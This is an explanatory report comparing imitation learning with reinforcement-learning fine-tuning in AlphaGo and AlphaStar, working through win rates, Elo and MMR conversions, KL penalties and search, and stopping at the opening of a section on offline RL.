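# How much reinforcement learning adds to imitation in game-playing agents

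## Imitation, reinforcement learning and how playing strength is measured

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses actions in a game such as Go, StarCraft II or Minecraft. Developers trained several well-known agents in two stages. First, a neural network learned to copy recorded games, usually games between people. Then the network played the game itself and was rewarded for winning or scoring. An early example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Silver, Huang and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* that after the second stage, AlphaGo's network won more than 80% of games against the version that had only copied people.

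Agents that copy human play and then train to win get stronger. This report asks how much stronger they get, and whether the gain comes from sharpening, new skills or both. A *policy* is a function, here a neural network, that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. *Sharpening* means raising the probability of behavior that the policy from the copying stage already produces at a usable rate. A *new skill* is behavior that the policy from the copying stage does not produce within a stated, realistic number of attempts.

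### Copying and winning as training objectives

Behavior cloning trains a policy to predict the action a recorded player took. The recordings are the *demonstrations*, and the policy that comes out is the *clone*. Training lowers a quantity called the negative log-likelihood, which Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, a study of StarCraft II agents, write in essentially this form:

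L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy π gave to the player's action aₜ in situation sₜ, and the sum runs over the steps of the recording. A step adds 0.69 to the loss if the policy gave the player's move a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if it gave the move a probability of 0.05. Language models learn to predict the next word in the same way. The formula does not take into account who won the game.

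Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy on the rewards its actions bring. AlphaGo's version is about the simplest of the policy-gradient methods. The agent plays a game to the end and receives an outcome z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ for every move the agent made:

Δθ ∝ z · ∂ log π(aₜ | sₜ) / ∂θ

The derivative is the direction in which to change the weights to make the move more probable. The update makes every move of the game more probable after a win and less probable after a loss, whether or not the move was good. One game therefore gives very little information about any one move, and the method needs a great many games to make the moves that occur more often in wins more probable than the others. Silver and colleagues used 10,000 batches of 128 games. They started training from the clone's weights, which is called *RL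 fine-tuning*, and had the agent play against earlier copies of itself, which is called *self-play*.

Without z, the update would be the cloning update applied to the agent's own moves. Including z changes the result considerably. Suppose that in some position 70% of the recorded players made a sound move, which leads to a win 60% of the time, and 30% made a mistake, which leads to a win 20% of the time. The cloning loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the recorded frequencies, so the clone learns to play the sound move 70% of the time and the mistake 30% of the time. From this position it wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% of its games.

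The policy gradient trains the same clone on the outcomes of its games. The average outcome is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 after the sound move and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 after the mistake. The expected update toward the sound move is proportional to the difference, 0.8, times 0.7 × 0.3. It stays positive as long as the mistake has any probability left, so training drives the mistake's probability toward zero and the win rate toward 60%.

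*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result about the cloning part of this example. With unlimited data from a group of players and some simplifying assumptions, a clone reproduces the average of their move probabilities. An agent that samples its moves from that average cannot do better than the best player in the group.

There is, however, a way to suppress the mistake without any reward. A network computes a raw score y for each action and turns the scores into probabilities, and a setting called the *temperature*, β, controls how concentrated those probabilities are:

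π(a | s) = exp(yₐ / β) / Σ exp(y / β)

At β = 1 the clone in the example plays 70/30. At β = 0.5 it plays about 84/16, and near zero it always plays its most likely move. Zhang and colleagues tested this in chess with a model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000. At a temperature of 0.001, it played at about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500, but one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. They explain that a low temperature works like a majority vote, which removes blunders that differ from player to player. The vote fails when most players make the same mistake. If 70% of the players in the example had chosen the bad move, a low temperature would make the clone choose it every time, while the policy gradient would still push the clone away from it.

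Changing the sampling temperature can alter a clone's strength enough to affect a comparison with its RL-trained successor. In StarCraft II, Mathieu and colleagues raised their clone's win rate against one of the game's built-in opponents from 84% to 88% just by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8.

### Why a clone can play worse than its demonstrators

Clones can also be much weaker than the players they copied. One reason is *compounding error*, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a task lasts T steps and the clone errs with probability ε per step in the situations its demonstrator visited. If errors didn't affect later situations, the clone would make about Tε of them. But an error can take the clone into situations the demonstrator never visited, where the data give no guidance,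 and it may then keep erring until the end. The expected number of errors can therefore be as high as T²ε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 errors instead of 0.1.

One of their experiments used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The clone of a human driver kept falling off, and more laps of demonstration did not help, because the laps were so similar that it learned little about recovering. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The clone would get stuck right against an obstacle, a position that was not in the demonstrations.

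Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The clone plays, the demonstrator supplies the correct action for each situation the clone reached, and the clone is retrained on the enlarged data. This involved no reward, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off the track. RL also trains an agent in the situations it gets itself into, so when RL improves a clone, part of the gain may come simply from training in those situations.

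DAgger does not always help. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case the quadratic growth in error is unavoidable, even for a learner that can consult the demonstrator as it plays. When actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025). Roboticists often have a robot carry out several actions per decision. The usual justification, given in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound.

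AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, shows how large the shortfall can be in a hard game. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues cloned games by the top 22% of players, then games won by players rated above 6,200. The clone's rating averaged 3,699. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from compounding error.

### KL penalties, search and offline RL

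A *KL penalty* keeps RL fine-tuning from straying too far. Training adds a cost that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy π and a reference policy μ, usually the clone. In one common form this is

KL(π ‖ μ) = Σₐ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)]

and it equals zero when the two policies agree. Vinyals and colleagues used such a penalty because an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will at first do worse if it builds aircraft, and will probably never stumble on the long sequence of actions that makes aircraft pay. The penalty kept human ways of playing in use long enough for training to improve them.

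*Search* means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search: it simulates many continuations, uses its policy to decide which moves to explore, estimates who is winning at the end of each line, and plays the move it explored most. Search can add a lot of strength without RL. AlphaGo's cloned network was rated 1517 alone and 2416 with a search that evaluated positions by playing them out with a second, faster clone.

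*Offline RL* learns from a fixed set of recorded games. Unlike cloning, it uses the results of those games, so it can favor moves that led to wins, but it cannot try out moves during training. Mathieu and colleagues estimate that StarCraft II has about 10²⁶ possible actions per step, so even millions of games leave nearly all of them untried, and an agent can easily overrate an untried action.

### Ratings and win rates

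The usual measure of playing strength is a rating. In the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. If A's rating is a and B's is b, then, leaving draws aside,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A player with an Elo rating of 1700 should win 76% of games against a player rated 1500, and so should a player rated 2700 against one rated 2500. Only the difference between ratings matters, so each group of researchers can choose where to fix its scale. Silver and colleagues tied theirs to the Go professional Fan Hui's rating of 2908, while Mathieu and colleagues set one of StarCraft II's built-in opponents at 1000. An Elo of 1500 on one of these scales therefore can't be compared with 1500 on the other.

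Battle.net, the online service where people play ranked StarCraft II, uses a match-making rating, or MMR. It works like Elo, but each point represents a smaller difference in skill. In the model that Vinyals and colleagues took from the game's publisher, a player rated a beats a player rated b with a probability of roughly Φ((a − b)/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 200 MMR therefore gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of about 400 MMR gives the same 76% chance as a lead of 200 Elo points.

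A win rate alone is much less informative, because it depends on the opponent. AlphaGo's cloned network, playing without search, won 99% of its games against the program GnuGo, 55% against Pachi and 8% against Crazy Stone. Win rates against weak opponents also obscure differences between strong agents. In the tests by Mathieu and colleagues, the best AlphaStar clone beat the built-in opponent in 94% of games and the final, RL-trained AlphaStar beat it in 100%. Their Elo ratings were 1545 and 2968, a gap at which the clone would be expected to win about one game in 3,600 against the final AlphaStar. The higher rating is imprecise, because the Elo formula gives no finite rating to a player that wins every game, and the final AlphaStar nearly did.

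Ratings are also limited because one number per player cannot show who does well against whom. AlphaGo's cloned network was rated 219 points above Pachi, which predicts a win rate of 78%, but it won only 55% of their games. In StarCraft II, agents can form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million such cycles among the agents they trained, with a win rate of at least 70% at every link. Nearly all involved agents trained specifically to find weaknesses in others, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. An agent can therefore improve against its training opponents and still lose to a strategy it has not faced.

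## AlphaGo's policy network before and after self-play

AlphaGo gives an unusually direct comparison between imitation and RL, because its developers kept copies of its policy network from before and after self-play. It plays Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can search all the continuations. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, becoming the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap.

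### The two training stages

The clone has 13 layers. Its input is a stack of 48 grids that mark, for example, where each player's stones are, how recently each was played and how many empty points border each group. Silver and colleagues collected 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the upper end of the amateur scale. They set aside a million positions for testing and trained the network on the rest, which they rotated and mirrored because the rules of Go are the same in all eight orientations of the board. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

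The network predicted the human move in 57.0% of the test positions. This result came from a large version with 256 filters (learned pattern detectors) per layer, whose predictions the team averaged over the board's eight orientations. The version that AlphaGo used against Fan Hui had 192 filters per layer and scored 55.4% without averaging. The network could miss the human move and still choose a good one, because strong players often disagree and several moves may be equally good. In a test reported in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang et al., 2014), a 6 dan player on the team guessed the recorded move in about 52% of positions.

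Small differences in accuracy can go with large differences in strength. A clone with 256 filters instead of 192 was half a percentage point more accurate, but it won 67% of its games against the smaller one. A clone that received 12 of the 48 input grids was 0.7 points less accurate and won 30%.

For the second stage, Silver and colleagues trained a copy of the clone with REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method described above. For each batch of games, they drew an opponent at random from a pool that at first held only the clone. They added the current network to the pool every 500 batches. Playing a mixture of opponents kept the network from learning to beat only its latest version. Training ran for 10,000 batches, or 1.28 million games, and took one day on 50 GPUs. RL used about a twentieth of the GPU time that imitation did, although it went through eight times as many games as the human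 records contain.

The team went through this stage twice. On the second pass they had a value network, which predicts the outcome of a game from a position, and they subtracted its prediction v from the actual outcome z:

Δθ ∝ (z − v(sₜ)) · ∂ log π(aₜ | sₜ) / ∂θ

If the value network rates a position at +0.9 and the player wins, a move from that position gets a credit of 0.1 instead of 1. If the player loses, the move gets −1.9. Moves in games that were already decided therefore add less noise to training. Silver and colleagues found that this adjustment made the network slightly stronger.

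### What self-play added

In the match that the RL network won with more than 80%, neither side used search, and the RL network sampled its moves instead of always playing the most likely one. Solving the Elo formula for the rating gap gives

gap = 400 · log₁₀(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 240 points

The methods section of the AlphaGo paper prints the Elo formula with exp where the usual version has a power of 10. With exp, an 80% win rate would mean a gap of about 555 points instead of about 240. This looks like a mistake, because Silver and colleagues also write that a 230-point gap means a 79% chance of winning, which is correct for base 10, while exp would make it 64%. They equate 230 points with roughly one amateur dan rank, so a day of self-play improved the network by about one rank.

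That is a solid but not enormous gain. For comparison, the clone with 256 filters, which had no RL, was about 120 points stronger than the one with 192.

One reason to be careful with the 80% win rate is that the clone was also a training opponent. It was the only one for the first 500 batches, and if the team drew opponents uniformly and never removed any, it was the opponent in about 18% of all games. Some of the RL network's advantage could therefore come from having learned the clone's weaknesses. Its results against other programs suggest that this is not the main explanation. Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, chooses its moves by Monte Carlo search and was not in the training pool. The RL network won 85% of its games against Pachi, again without using search.

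The other reason is sampling. Suppose a clone gives blunders a combined probability of 1% at every turn. Over the 75 moves it makes in a typical game, it will blunder at least once in 53% of games. If RL cuts the 1% to 0.1%, the share of games with a blunder falls to 7%. But if the blunders are never the most likely move, a low temperature would also remove them, as in the chess experiments described above. Silver and colleagues did not report a match between the RL network and a clone playing at low temperature, so it is unclear how much of the 240 points lowering the temperature alone would have recovered.

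### Why 85% against 11% is not the effect of RL

Silver and colleagues compared the 85% with an earlier result against Pachi. The previous best network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games. That was a different network from AlphaGo's own imitation-trained one, so the two figures don't show AlphaGo before and after self-play, though they are easy to read that way. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), who rebuilt AlphaGo's pipeline, made this mistake in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, where they reported 11% as the score of AlphaGo's own imitation-trained network.

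The 11% comes from an older, different network that Maddison and three colleagues built in 2014, before all four worked on AlphaGo. It had 12 layers and 36 input grids, and it always played its most probable move. The best network in a rival group's paper, *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014), predicted 44.4% of moves.

AlphaGo's own clone did far better than 11%, winning 55% of its games against Pachi in the AlphaGo team's tournament. In that tournament, Pachi ran 400,000 simulated games per move, four times as many as in the games that produced the 85% and 11% win rates.

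Converting the scores against Pachi to Elo shows how much each stage contributed to the improvement. The other clone's 11% puts it 363 points below Pachi, while AlphaGo's clone, at 55%, is 35 points above Pachi and the RL network, at 85%, is 301 above. About 400 of the 664 points between the lowest and highest therefore separate the two clones, and about 270 separate AlphaGo's clone from its RL network. The 270 is rough because the 95% confidence interval for the clone's score runs from 47% to 62%, which moves the gap by about 50 points either way. Pachi also ran four times as many simulations against AlphaGo's clone as against the RL network, which presumably made it stronger. With equal simulations, the clone would probably have scored above 55%, and the gap would be smaller. Still, the estimate is close to the 240 points from the direct match, which makes the 240 more believable.

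It is less obvious why AlphaGo's clone was so much better than the 2014 one. Both teams used the same number of KGS games, and the accuracies are almost the same, 55.4% and 55.2%. The newer network had an extra layer and more input grids, including a set marking how many of the player's own stones a move would expose to capture. AlphaGo's clone lost many games when it had fewer grids, so the additional inputs may explain much of the difference, but nobody has published how much each change contributed.

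Other researchers improved clones by a similar amount without RL. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) trained a series of networks by imitation and tested them against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The first network learned from KGS games to predict one move ahead, and it won 27.3% of its games. The second, which learned from a collection that included professional games, received a few more inputs and predicted the next three moves, won 59.0%. After some tuning of the learning rate, it became darkfores2, which won 72.6%. The total gain was about 340 Elo points, more than self-play added to AlphaGo's clone.

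| Network | Training | Pachi's simulations per move | Games won | Elo relative to Pachi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison and colleagues | Imitation | 100,000 | 11% | −363 |
| AlphaGo's clone | Imitation | 400,000 | 55% | +35 |
| darkfores2, by Tian and Zhu | Imitation | 100,000 | 72.6% | +169 |
| AlphaGo's RL network | Imitation, then RL | 100,000 | 85% | +301 |

Tian and Zhu used a newer version of Pachi, so the 132-point gap between the last two rows is only a rough guide. The network in Wu and colleagues' reconstruction won 70% of its games against Pachi after imitation and one round of RL, slightly less than darkfores2 won with imitation alone. A win rate against Pachi depends at least as much on how well the imitation network was built and trained as on whether RL followed.

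### Why the clone was the better guide for search

AlphaGo used the imitation network in its search, even though the RL network was the stronger player, because Silver and colleagues found that the full program played better that way. They suggest that this is because people choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas RL optimizes for the single best one.

The search formula shows why diversity matters. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest sum of two terms. The first, Q, is the average result of the simulations that have already gone through that move. The second is a bonus,

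u(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where P(s, a) is the policy network's probability for the move, N(s) is the number of simulations that have gone through the position, N(s, a) is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant, which the team set to 5.

Suppose the search has run 10,000 simulations from a position, and a move needs a bonus of at least 0.1 to be tried again. If the policy network gives the move a probability of 5%, the bonus stays above 0.1 until the search has tried the move about 250 times. At a probability of 0.05%, the bonus drops below 0.1 after two tries. If the move is brilliant but works only with an exact follow-up, the search may well find that follow-up in 250 simulations but almost certainly won't in two.

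When the policy network plays alone, every bad move it samples hurts its position, but ignoring a second good move does little harm if it already has one. When it suggests moves to a search, a bad suggestion wastes some simulations, but leaving out the right move can lose the game. REINFORCE trains the network to play alone. It lowers the probability of any move that tends to lose when the network itself plays the rest of the game, including moves that would win if a search worked out the continuation.

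The RL network has the same structure as the clone and takes the same time to run, so speed can't explain why it does worse in search. The difference must come from the probabilities the two networks assign to moves. Speed can make a stronger network worse for search, as it did with the most accurate clone, which had 256 filters and averaged over eight orientations. That clone won 69% of its games against the standard clone when both played alone. Inside AlphaGo's search it won 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5 and the search got far fewer of them.

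The diversity explanation is a conjecture. Silver and colleagues introduced it with the word "presumably", and they did not report how much better the clone performed in search or how spread out the two networks' probabilities were.

Some related evidence comes from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained two networks to imitate a search program. One learned to predict the move the search chose. The other learned to predict the share of simulations the search spent on each move, so its training also included information about the runners-up. The second network was slightly worse at predicting the chosen move (47.7% error against 47.0%) but about 50 Elo points stronger. Anthony and colleagues add that a network meant to guide a search has to rate even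 the moves it would not play, because later searches will rely on those ratings. REINFORCE has no such move-by-move target because it trains only on the result of the game.

They also compared REINFORCE with repeated cloning of the search, where each new clone guides a stronger search for the next one to copy. Both methods started from the same cloned network, and repeated cloning produced stronger policies faster. AlphaGo Zero, the successor that learned Go without human games, trained its policy in essentially this way. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) introduces another alternative to REINFORCE, a self-play method for Go that doesn't search during training. AlphaGo's clone therefore gained its 240 points from one day of training with a simple method, and a better RL method might have added more.

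### What the value network took from RL

RL did contribute to the finished AlphaGo, through the value network. This network estimates the expected outcome z if both players follow some policy π from position s onward:

v(s) = E[z | s, both players follow π]

The value network benefits if π, the policy that plays its training games, is strong. Weak players often lose from winning positions, so a value network trained on their games would rate those positions too low. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better with a value network trained on the RL network's games than with one trained on the clone's.

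The AlphaGo team first trained a value network on the human games, and it overfitted badly. Consecutive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorized results instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore generated 30 million new games and took a single position from each. To make the positions more varied, the imitation-trained policy network played the opening, up to a randomly chosen point. The team then had one legal move played at random, and the RL network played both sides to the end. The value network was trained on the position right after the random move, paired with the game's final result. With these data, the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions. Training took a week on 50 GPUs.

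In the tournament, AlphaGo was rated 2416 with search but no RL, and adding the value network raised its rating to 2890. RL fine-tuning of the policy can account for at most that 474-point gain, and probably much less, since a value network trained on the clone's games would have produced some of it.

Which network was better therefore depended on how it was used. The RL network was about 240 points stronger when playing alone and better at finishing the games used to train the value network, but it was worse at suggesting moves to a search. That last result is what one would expect if self-play mostly sharpened the imitation network, moving probability from its other candidate moves to its best ones. A program that can check thousands of continuations would then do better with the original probabilities. The RL network may also have learned moves that the imitation network would almost never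 have played. Finding out would require examining the moves themselves, because win rates don't show which moves were played.

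## AlphaStar's imitation agent and league-trained agent on the StarCraft II ladder

Reinforcement learning improved AlphaStar far more than it improved AlphaGo's policy network, which gained about one amateur rank from self-play. DeepMind rated AlphaStar's imitation agent and its league-trained agent on the same public ladder of human players.

In StarCraft II, each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own units and buildings. Players start with a small base and a few workers, gather resources and build an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Both sides act at the same time, and each sees only what is near its own units. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions.

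### Imitation in two rounds

Vinyals and colleagues trained one clone per race on 971,000 recorded games from players rated above 3,500 MMR, the top 22%. At each step, the network predicted what the player did, with which units, where, and how long the player waited before acting again. It also received statistics on the player's strategy: the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and a list of everything the player had at any point in the game. The team blanked out these statistics 10% of the time so the clone also learned to play without them, as it later did against people.

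In the second round, the team fine-tuned the clones on 16,000 winning replays by players above 6,200 MMR, roughly the top 0.1%. This raised their win rate against the game's "elite" built-in bot from 87% to 96% when both sides played Protoss, a gain of about 220 Elo points.

The first round of training, on a wider range of players, was necessary because games by the very best players are scarce. Mathieu and colleagues trained a clone only on players above 6,000 MMR, which left 65,000 of 2.8 million recordings. It beat a built-in bot in 65% of games, while a clone of everyone above 3,500 MMR won 84%. A clone trained only on the top players' wins won 51%, and one trained on everyone above 3,500 and then fine-tuned on the top players' wins won 89%.

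With a similar number of replays, though, imitating stronger players produces a better agent. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) built a Terran agent similar to AlphaStar and compared imitation training on two sets of replays of similar size. The agent trained on players above 5,300 MMR peaked at a win rate of about 85% against the elite bot, about ten percentage points higher than the agent trained on players above 4,300.

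### League training

The RL stage started from the fine-tuned clones and gave a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. As in AlphaGo's second pass, a value network helped assign credit to individual actions. During training, this network also received information from the opponent's side of the game. In a smaller test, removing that information reduced the agent's average win rate from 82% to 22%.

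Strategies in StarCraft II can form cycles, so an agent in plain self-play may learn to beat its latest version and forget how to beat an older one. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained 12 agents together in a league, which also kept frozen copies of earlier agents as opponents.

Three were *main agents*, one per race, and these were the agents that eventually played on the ladder. They spent at least 35% of their games on self-play and half on frozen copies from the whole league. The remaining 15% went to old main agents they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters, if there were any. The league chose most of the frozen opponents by difficulty. If the main agent beat an opponent with probability x, that opponent's chance of selection was proportional to

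(1 − x)ᵖ

where p controls how strongly the choice favors hard opponents. With p = 2, for example, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

Three *main exploiters* trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion training steps, the league saved a frozen copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation agent. Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. Each time the league saved a copy of one, that exploiter had a 25% chance of being reset. Training took 44 days, with 32 Google TPU chips per agent, and produced almost 900 frozen players.

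Human play still influenced the agents during RL. A KL penalty kept their action probabilities close to the imitation agent's. In some games, the main agents also received build-order statistics from a randomly chosen human replay and earned extra reward for matching them.

### The ladder test

The agents played on Battle.net's European server in the summer of 2019. Blizzard, the game's publisher, let players opt in to possible matches against AlphaStar and counted the results toward their ratings. The accounts were anonymous, so players didn't know which games were against the AI.

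The imitation agents played 30 games per race, starting from a new account. A midpoint version, after 27 days of league training, played 60 games per race and reached the top 0.5% of players. Players had identified the accounts after 50 games, so the team stopped while the version's rating was still rising. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, the players had noticed three accounts with exactly the same number of games. The final agents played 30 more games per race, spread over several accounts that started near the midpoint version's ratings.

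| Race | Clone's MMR | Final agent's MMR | Difference | Final agent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 2,101 | 18 of 30 |
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 2,668 | 25 of 30 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 2,291 | 18 of 30 |
| Average | 3,699 | 6,053 | 2,353 | 61 of 90 in total |

AlphaStar's imitation agents had an average rating above that of 84% of ranked players. The three final league-trained agents ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 players, and all three reached Grandmaster, the highest league.

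Battle.net calculated the clones' ratings, while Vinyals and colleagues calculated the final agents' ratings from game results using Blizzard's formula. This difference is unlikely to matter much, because their method gave 6,334 for 200 games by the professional Dario Wünsch, compared with Battle.net's average of 6,336.

For the average difference, the same formula gives

P(final agent beats clone) ≈ Φ(2,353 / 568) = Φ(4.14) ≈ 0.99998

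so the clone would win about one game in 58,000.

The gap is certainly enormous, but the figure of 58,000 shouldn't be taken literally. Nobody reported a ladder match between the two agents. Both ratings come from games against people, and Battle.net usually pairs players of similar strength. Vinyals and colleagues found that real win rates followed the formula closely, but games between similar players provide little evidence of whether it holds at a gap of more than 2,000 points. At that distance, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. A logistic curve, the kind Elo uses, can stay within one percentage point of Φ everywhere and still give the clone one win in about 1,150 games.

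Small changes in the ratings also greatly change the implied win rate. The Terran gap implies that the imitation agent would win about one game in 9,000, and the Protoss gap about one in 760,000. Each final rating is based on only 30 games, so it is uncertain by roughly 250 to 300 points in either direction.

The ladder results also cover only games against people who didn't know who their opponent was and couldn't prepare. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that AlphaStar remained vulnerable to strategies it had not seen.

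### The gap between the clone and its demonstrators

The clone played at about 3,700, although its last training games came from winners rated above 6,200. Its rating was barely above the cutoff for the first round of imitation, and nearly three quarters of the players above that cutoff ranked higher. RL then raised the agents to an average of 6,053, about 150 points below the second round's cutoff of 6,200. The agents therefore needed RL to reach roughly the level of the players they had already been trained to copy.

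The clone's choice of strategy may not have been the main problem. Wang and colleagues compared 400 games that their own clone played against itself with 400 human games on the same map. Their clone built about as many bases, workers and barracks as people did, and relied about as much on Marines, the basic infantry. These counts don't capture timing or how well a player fights, but they suggest that a clone can learn what strong players build without learning to play as well as they do.

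Random sampling explains at most a small part of the gap between AlphaStar's clones and its final agents. Mathieu and colleagues' fine-tuned clone won 90% of its games against a built-in bot at a sampling temperature of 1 and 95% at 0.8. That increase equals about 130 Elo points, or very roughly 270 MMR, which is a little over a tenth of the gap.

Compounding error probably explains more. Winners rated above 6,200 seldom neglect their economy or leave their army in the wrong place, so their replays contain few examples of how to recover from these mistakes. In Mathieu and colleagues' data, a player acts about 1,250 times per game, so there are many chances for one mistake to lead to another.

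### How much RL depended on human data

Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of the human data in a smaller experiment with one map, Protoss against Protoss, only main agents and 10 billion training steps. That is around 6% of the steps a main agent received in the full league, based on calculations in *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which describes a smaller reconstruction of AlphaStar. The agents' ratings come from games against a fixed group of test agents, on a scale where a bot that never acts has a rating of 0.

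| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| RL with no human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Clone without RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with build-order statistics as well | 1,540 |

Like the AlphaGo paper, the AlphaStar paper appears to misprint the Elo formula, with e in place of 10. The clone's 333-point lead over the elite bot gives a predicted win rate of 87% with 10, but 70% with e. The team measured 87% for the Protoss clone before fine-tuning.

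The agent trained by reinforcement learning without human data barely learned to play. At an Elo rating of 149, it would beat the very easy bot in fewer than one game in five. More training would presumably have helped, but the experiment can't show how much.

RL that started from the clone but had no other human guidance gained only 84 points, enough to win 62% of games against the clone. The KL penalty added another 380 points and the build-order statistics another 140. The complete version would win about 97% of its games against the clone. Most of RL's gain in this experiment therefore depended on keeping the agent close to human play during training.

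One explanation is that, under unrestricted RL, the agent lost human skills almost as fast as it improved others. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's post announcing the results, describes a similar problem in which the agent concentrates on the strategies that are easier to improve and abandons the rest before it has learned to play them well.

The choice of opponents mattered as well. In the same simplified setting, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The exploiters were extra agents that also had to be trained, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better opponents from that of more computation.

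How much a KL penalty helps depends on the policy it refers to. Han and colleagues had a weaker clone than AlphaStar's, which they attributed to a smaller network and to using only games between Zerg players. They concluded that holding the main agent close to this clone kept it from improving efficiently. When they added a penalty for moving away from a recent version of the main agent, the agent became much stronger.

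### Recovered skill or new skill

One interpretation of AlphaStar's improvement is that RL recovered skill already in the human data. The final agents ended up near the level of the best demonstrators. Vinyals and colleagues report that the clone could build every unit and varied its play between games, so it had learned parts of many strategies. The KL penalty also helped RL greatly, which means that much stronger policies existed fairly close to the clone.

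From the published rating curves, Han and colleagues infer that an exploiter reset to the clone could become competitive with the main agents in a single training period, which they put at one to two days. The inference is loose, because league exploiters usually kept their weights when the league saved a copy, and the main exploiters' performance fell as training went on. If correct, it would be strong evidence that the clone was close to playing well, although even one period could involve around a million games, about as many as in the entire human dataset.

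In one respect, the final agents seem to have narrowed what they had copied. Han and colleagues counted the units in AlphaStar's ladder games and found that its Zerg agent built only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens for its army against other Zerg players. This looks like sharpening, with RL concentrating play on a few of the clone's many options.

The other reading is that RL gave the agent skill the clone never had. In DeepMind's post, Diego Schwimer, a professional player who advised the project, calls AlphaStar's play "unimaginably unusual", with a style entirely its own. More specifically, Wang and colleagues' agent won in a match against a professional known as TIME with a mass of landed Vikings, aircraft that can also fight on the ground. People seldom play this way, and some players began to copy it. But the clone may sometimes have played this way too, and Wang and colleagues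 did not report how often it tried.

Their agent also shows that the gains from RL can carry over to situations outside RL training. After 58 days, the main agents were about 1,500 Elo points above the clone, although they had trained only on one map and against other Terran players. The table shows results on that map against a built-in bot that cheats by seeing everything and gathering resources faster.

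| Opponent's race | Clone's win rate | Win rate after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Terran | 29% | 100% |
| Protoss | 10% | 100% |
| Zerg | 11% | 99% |

The agent had not played against Protoss or Zerg during RL, so it can't have improved merely by learning its training opponents' habits. But the clone already beat this bot in at least a tenth of games, so RL made an existing skill reliable.

AlphaStar's clone would almost never beat a Grandmaster, so RL did add a new skill if that means something the clone practically never does. But RL could have added it entirely by making the agent more reliable at choosing individual actions. If a player had to get all 1,250 actions in a game right to play at Grandmaster level, a clone that got each one right 99% of the time would manage a full game about once in 286,000 attempts. If RL raised the 99% to 99.9%, the agent would manage it in 29% of games. Players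 can make many mistakes in a real game and still play at that level, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an agent can gain such a skill just by more reliably choosing actions the clone already favored.

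## Reinforcement learning from recorded StarCraft II games alone

AlphaStar's league agents learned from the results of games and from an enormous amount of new play, while their clones had neither. Offline RL adds only the results, so if an offline agent plays better than a clone of the same recordings, the improvement should come from the results and not from new play.

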